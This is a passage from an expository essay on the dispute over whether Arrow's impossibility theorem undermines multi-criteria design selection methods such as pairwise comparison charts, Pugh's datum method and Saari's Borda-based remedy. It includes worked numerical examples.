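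The theorem also requires every judge to compare every pair. If nobody has compared options 1 and 2, ratio independence forces the group to rank them the same way whatever the judges say about the other options.

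## The dispute over Arrow's theorem in engineering design

Engineers often choose between designs by comparing them on several criteria and combining the results. Since 1996, they have argued about whether Arrow's theorem undermines these methods. The argument was first about groups of customers but soon turned to the single designer who must balance cost against weight and safety.

### Criteria as voters

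A designer who compares designs on several criteria has one ranking for each criterion, so criteria can take the place of voters in Arrow's framework. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, gives an example with four designs:

| Design | Weight (kg) | Power per tonne (bhp) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 300 | 6,300 |
| b | 1,050 | 314 | 6,600 |
| c | 1,100 | 318 | 7,000 |
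| d | 1,300 | 308 | 6,200 |

Lower weight, higher power per tonne and lower cost are better. The ranking by weight is a, b, c, d. By power per tonne it is c, b, d, a, and by cost it is d, a, b, c. Design a beats b on two of the three criteria, b beats d on two, and d beats a on two. These three designs have the same pattern of rankings as the options in Condorcet's example. Including c gives a cycle through all four designs, because b beats c on two criteria and c beats d on two.

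The figures are exact, yet a designer who counts criteria has no best design.

### Hazelrigg's conclusion

The engineer George Hazelrigg started the dispute with a paper about customers. He claimed that the satisfaction of a group of customers as a whole "does not exist" (quoted in Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013, *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*). He concluded that two popular approaches, Total Quality Management and Quality Function Deployment, "are logically inconsistent and can lead to highly erroneous results".

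This goes further than Arrow's theorem. The theorem implies that a firm with only its customers' rankings cannot combine them by a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions. But a firm can also ask how much each customer would pay for a feature and add up the answers, although the total gives more influence to customers with more money. Hazelrigg's criticism is sound for methods that use only rankings, since each of them must break at least one condition.

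### Trading one criterion for another

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering. Their main reason was that many design methods explicitly compare degrees of preference, which Arrow's framework does not allow.

This argument appeals to both cardinality and comparability, but it depends mostly on comparability. By Sen's theorem, Arrow's conclusion still holds for interval scales without comparability. If a designer scores every design from 0 to 10 on cost and on safety, the scores help only if the designer can also say how many points on cost are worth one point on safety.

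Such comparisons are easier to defend between criteria than between people. One designer can decide how much more to pay to save a kilogram, but two people may have no common standard for deciding whose loss matters more.

In Gaertner's example, the designer could divide power per tonne by weight and by cost. If design a is set to 1, b scores 0.95, c 0.87 and d 0.80. The cycle disappears because d beats a by only 3% on power per tonne and 2% on cost, while a is 23% lighter. But this formula treats a 1% change as equally important on every criterion. If weight counted less than about a sixth as much as each of the other criteria, d would come first, and the measurements do not determine how much weight should count.

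Gaertner describes a similar debate in the philosophy of science, where Samir Okasha treated criteria for a good theory, such as accuracy and simplicity, as voters. To avoid Arrow's impossibility result, Okasha proposed ranking all the theories by a Bayesian score, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that theory. This formula comes from probability theory, and engineers have no comparable theory that gives them a formula for trading cost against weight.

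A designer can infer the right trade-offs from choices between complete designs. This is useful if the designer has clear preferences about some designs and wants to extend them to others. However, it assumes that overall preferences already exist, whereas Arrow's problem is to derive them from separate rankings.

Scott and Antonsson also argued that engineering preferences are usually single-peaked, because on nearly every requirement less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. This is true of each criterion on its own scale, but single-peakedness prevents majority cycles only if a single arrangement of the designs suits all the criteria. No arrangement does so in Gaertner's example, because a, b and d follow Condorcet's pattern.

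Their third argument was that designs must meet fixed constraints, such as safety regulations. Gaertner doubts that constraints are enough to make rankings single-peaked. In the example, a weight limit of 1,200 kg removes d and leaves no cycle, but a cost limit of 6,800 removes only c and leaves the cycle of a, b and d.

### Franssen's reply

In 2005, the philosopher Maarten Franssen answered that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as voting, so Arrow's theorem applies to both teams and single designers. His argument is correct for methods that use only the ranking on each criterion. It does not refute Scott and Antonsson where a designer can make meaningful trade-offs, because Arrow's framework leaves out the information those trade-offs depend on.

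Franssen acknowledged that elections normally treat all voters equally, whereas criteria are rarely equally important. The theorem still applies, because Arrow's conditions forbid a dictator but do not require equal treatment. In Gaertner's example, the cycle persists as long as each criterion has less than half of the total weight. If one criterion has more than half, the result matches that criterion's ranking.

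Franssen suggested that engineers consider methods from social choice theory, including majority rule and Kemeny's method. Kemeny's method chooses the ranking that agrees with as many individual pairwise preferences as possible. In the example, that ranking is a, b, c, d, which contradicts only the two-to-one majority for d over a. Kemeny's method avoids the cycle but violates IIA.

### Pairwise comparison charts

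Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, had already defended pairwise comparison charts, a method that does not satisfy IIA. A chart lists the designs along both its rows and its columns. The designer enters 1 where the row's design is better and 0 where it is worse, then adds up each row. Dym and colleagues show that the charts give the same results as Borda's rule, so arguments against other ways of combining pairwise votes do not apply to the charts.

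With one chart for each criterion, the totals in Gaertner's example are 5 for a, 5 for b, 4 for c and 4 for d. If the cost of d rises from 6,200 to 6,400, a becomes the cheapest design and its total rises to 6. Design a now ranks above b, although nothing about either has changed. The formula that divides power per tonne by weight and cost does not have this problem, because its ranking of a and b depends only on their own figures.

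Dym and colleagues accept that the charts violate IIA but question whether this matters much in practice. Gaertner quotes the paper's observation that such rankings "often produce good designs". This is modest evidence, since a method that often produces good designs can still do worse than an alternative. The violation also matters more in early design work, when engineers frequently add, revise and drop concepts, than in a final choice from a fixed list.

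### What information a method may use

According to Jacobs and colleagues, the dispute arose partly because Hazelrigg was writing about combining people's preferences, while Scott and Antonsson were writing about combining a design's performance on different criteria. Jacobs and colleagues restate Arrow's conditions for the second task, replacing options with designs and voters with criteria. They illustrate the difficulty with three concepts and four equally important criteria. The table gives each concept's grade from 1 (inadequate) to 5 (excellent), followed by points for its rank, from 1 for the worst to 3 for the best.

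| | A: grade, rank points | B: grade, rank points | C: grade, rank points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Safety | 5, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Controllability | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Revenue | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Total | 14, 8 | 13, 9 | 11, 7 |

A wins on grades and B wins on rank points. B leads A by one point each on yield, controllability and revenue under both systems. But A leads on safety by four points under grades and only two under rank points.

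Jacobs and colleagues attribute this reversal to a violation of independence. They argue that a five-point scale leaves room for two more concepts, which influence the result without appearing in the table. This is unconvincing, because a concept can deserve an "excellent" whatever other concepts exist. The reversal depends on cardinal information, meaning the size of the differences between grades. A should win only if the step from inadequate to excellent on safety is worth more than three one-grade steps on the other criteria, and rank points discard the information needed to decide this. The method that violates independence is rank points, which amount to Borda's rule.

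Jacobs and colleagues write that even ratio scales do not avoid the impossibility unless the criteria are comparable. A footnote makes an exception for measures that are never negative. Weight, cost and power all qualify, which is why the product formula worked for Gaertner's designs. But Jacobs and colleagues argue that the scores in a design table express judgments of how good a design is, and that such judgments hardly allow ratio scales. This is a strong objection to treating physical ratios as ratios of value, because halving a vehicle's weight does not necessarily make it twice as good.

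They accept that comparability makes suitable methods possible on every scale, but think that engineering criteria are very rarely all comparable. One reason is that trade-offs work only within limits. For example, no saving in cost compensates for a product so weak that it breaks. Designers can often handle this by rejecting such products first and making trade-offs among the rest.

Their other reason is that some people refuse to trade values such as safety for anything else. If safety always takes priority, it is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and cost matters only when designs are equally safe. Scott and Antonsson reject dictatorship by one criterion as irrational. A minimum safety standard is a more workable compromise, but someone must still decide how much safety above the minimum is worth.

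The same distinction explains a later disagreement. In 2009, Keeney wrote that many people, including Hazelrigg and Franssen, had misinterpreted Arrow's theorem. Jacobs and colleagues reply that nobody had misinterpreted it. Keeney assumed that people's utilities were comparable, as his weighted sums require, and Hazelrigg and Franssen did not.

### Pugh's method and the choice of datum

Much of the dispute concerns a method that the engineer Stuart Pugh developed. A team picks one design as a reference, called the datum, and rates every other design against it on each criterion as better (+), worse (−) or the same (0). The team then drops weak designs, adds new ones, picks a new datum and repeats the process until one design remains.

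Nicholson and Collopy (2019), in *Pugh Controlled Convergence and Social Choice Theory*, apply it to three microwave ovens. The ranking by power is B, A, C, by cost it is A, C, B, and by volume it is C, B, A. Subtracting the number of minuses from the number of pluses gives these scores:

| Datum | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A team that always made the winner the next datum would go from A to B to C and back to A. Only new designs or a different way of choosing could end the process.

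The datum can also affect the result when there is no cycle. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C on both power and cost, but B, C, A on volume. With C as the datum, A scores 1 and B scores 3. B wins because the method records only that both designs beat C on power and cost, not that A also beats B on them. Nicholson and Collopy count this as an error, since A beats each of the others on two of the three criteria. That is debatable, because Borda's rule gives A and B the same score.

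They also checked every possible combination of rankings for several numbers of designs and criteria. With four designs and five criteria, 38% of the combinations produced a cycle or what they consider an incorrect choice. This figure gives every combination equal weight and includes disputed cases like the last one, so it doesn't estimate how often real teams go wrong. Their more basic objection is that a plus doesn't show the size of an improvement. A 10% improvement in horsepower earns the same plus as a 200% one, even when the designers know the difference.

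Defenders of Pugh's method replied to Hazelrigg that the method involves no voting. Hazelrigg answered that teams vote twice, first to agree on each mark and then to combine the marks. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Pugh wrote that the scores "must not be summed algebraically". Objections to adding the marks therefore don't apply to his version, but later versions of the method calculate net scores. A team that follows Pugh's advice must still reach an overall judgment in some other way.

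### Saari's remedy

Saari traces these problems to treating each pair of options as a separate subsystem. Suppose a company compares Boston with Chicago on taxes, Chicago with Atlanta on available land, and Atlanta with Boston on parking. Each comparison may serve its own purpose well, but nothing ensures that the three results form a consistent ranking. Saari shows that IIA requires pairs to be treated separately in this way.

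His example for Pugh's method has five designs and three criteria. The first criterion ranks the designs A1, A2, A3, A4, A5 from best to worst. The second ranks them A2, A3, A4, A5, A1, and the third ranks them A3, A4, A5, A1, A2.

When A2 is the datum, only A1 beats it, so A1 seems best. But A3, A4 and A5 all beat A1 when A1 is the datum. The first comparison was misleading because it never tested A1 against those three designs.

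Saari's remedy is to compare all the designs on each criterion and remove the cyclic part of the results. This amounts to Borda's rule, or to the row geometric mean if the comparisons are ratios. The totals here are 9 for A3, 7 for A2, 6 for A4, 5 for A1 and 3 for A5. The method uses no datum, so the result cannot depend on the choice of one.

He also claims that the remedy meets all the conditions of his version of Arrow's theorem, including the one that corresponds to IIA. This is true only in the sense that, once the cyclic part is removed, the gap between two designs equals the difference between their scores. Those scores still depend on every other design, so the remedy violates IIA, as Borda's rule does.

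Saari's own example of a rank reversal raises a further difficulty. In it, A1 beats A2 by 11, A2 beats A3 by 11, A3 beats A4 by 15, and A4 beats A1 by 11. A3 also beats A1 by 2, and A2 beats A4 by 2. The row sums are 6 for A3, 2 for A2, −2 for A1 and −6 for A4. Removing A4 changes them to 9 for A1, 0 for A2 and −9 for A3, which reverses the order of the remaining three.

Saari blames the cycle for this reversal. But if we remove the cyclic part before dropping A4, the order stays A3, A2, A1, whereas dropping A4 first gives A1, A2, A3. The comparisons among A1, A2 and A3 are the same in both cases, so the amount of error attributed to them depends on whether A4 is on the list. This makes it hard to regard the cyclic part as simply noise in the data.

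### One decision maker

In *Toward a Theory of Systems Engineering*, Hazelrigg and Saari instead start from the statement "I want the best system I can get" and let one decision maker define "best". If that person's preferences are transitive, a best design can exist, and everyone on the project should make choices that serve those preferences. When the results are uncertain, the decision maker should choose the design with the highest expected utility. Hazelrigg and Saari propose to test methods such as the AHP, Pugh's method and Quality Function Deployment against this standard, because the evidence that these methods work is largely anecdotal.

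Relying on one person's overall preferences avoids the problem of combining different people's rankings, but it does not help a designer who is still unsure how to balance the criteria. Hazelrigg and Saari assume that decision makers know their own preferences precisely, and they regard mathematical aids for discovering those preferences as superfluous at best. But a designer who knew how to rank every design overall would have little use for a comparison chart.
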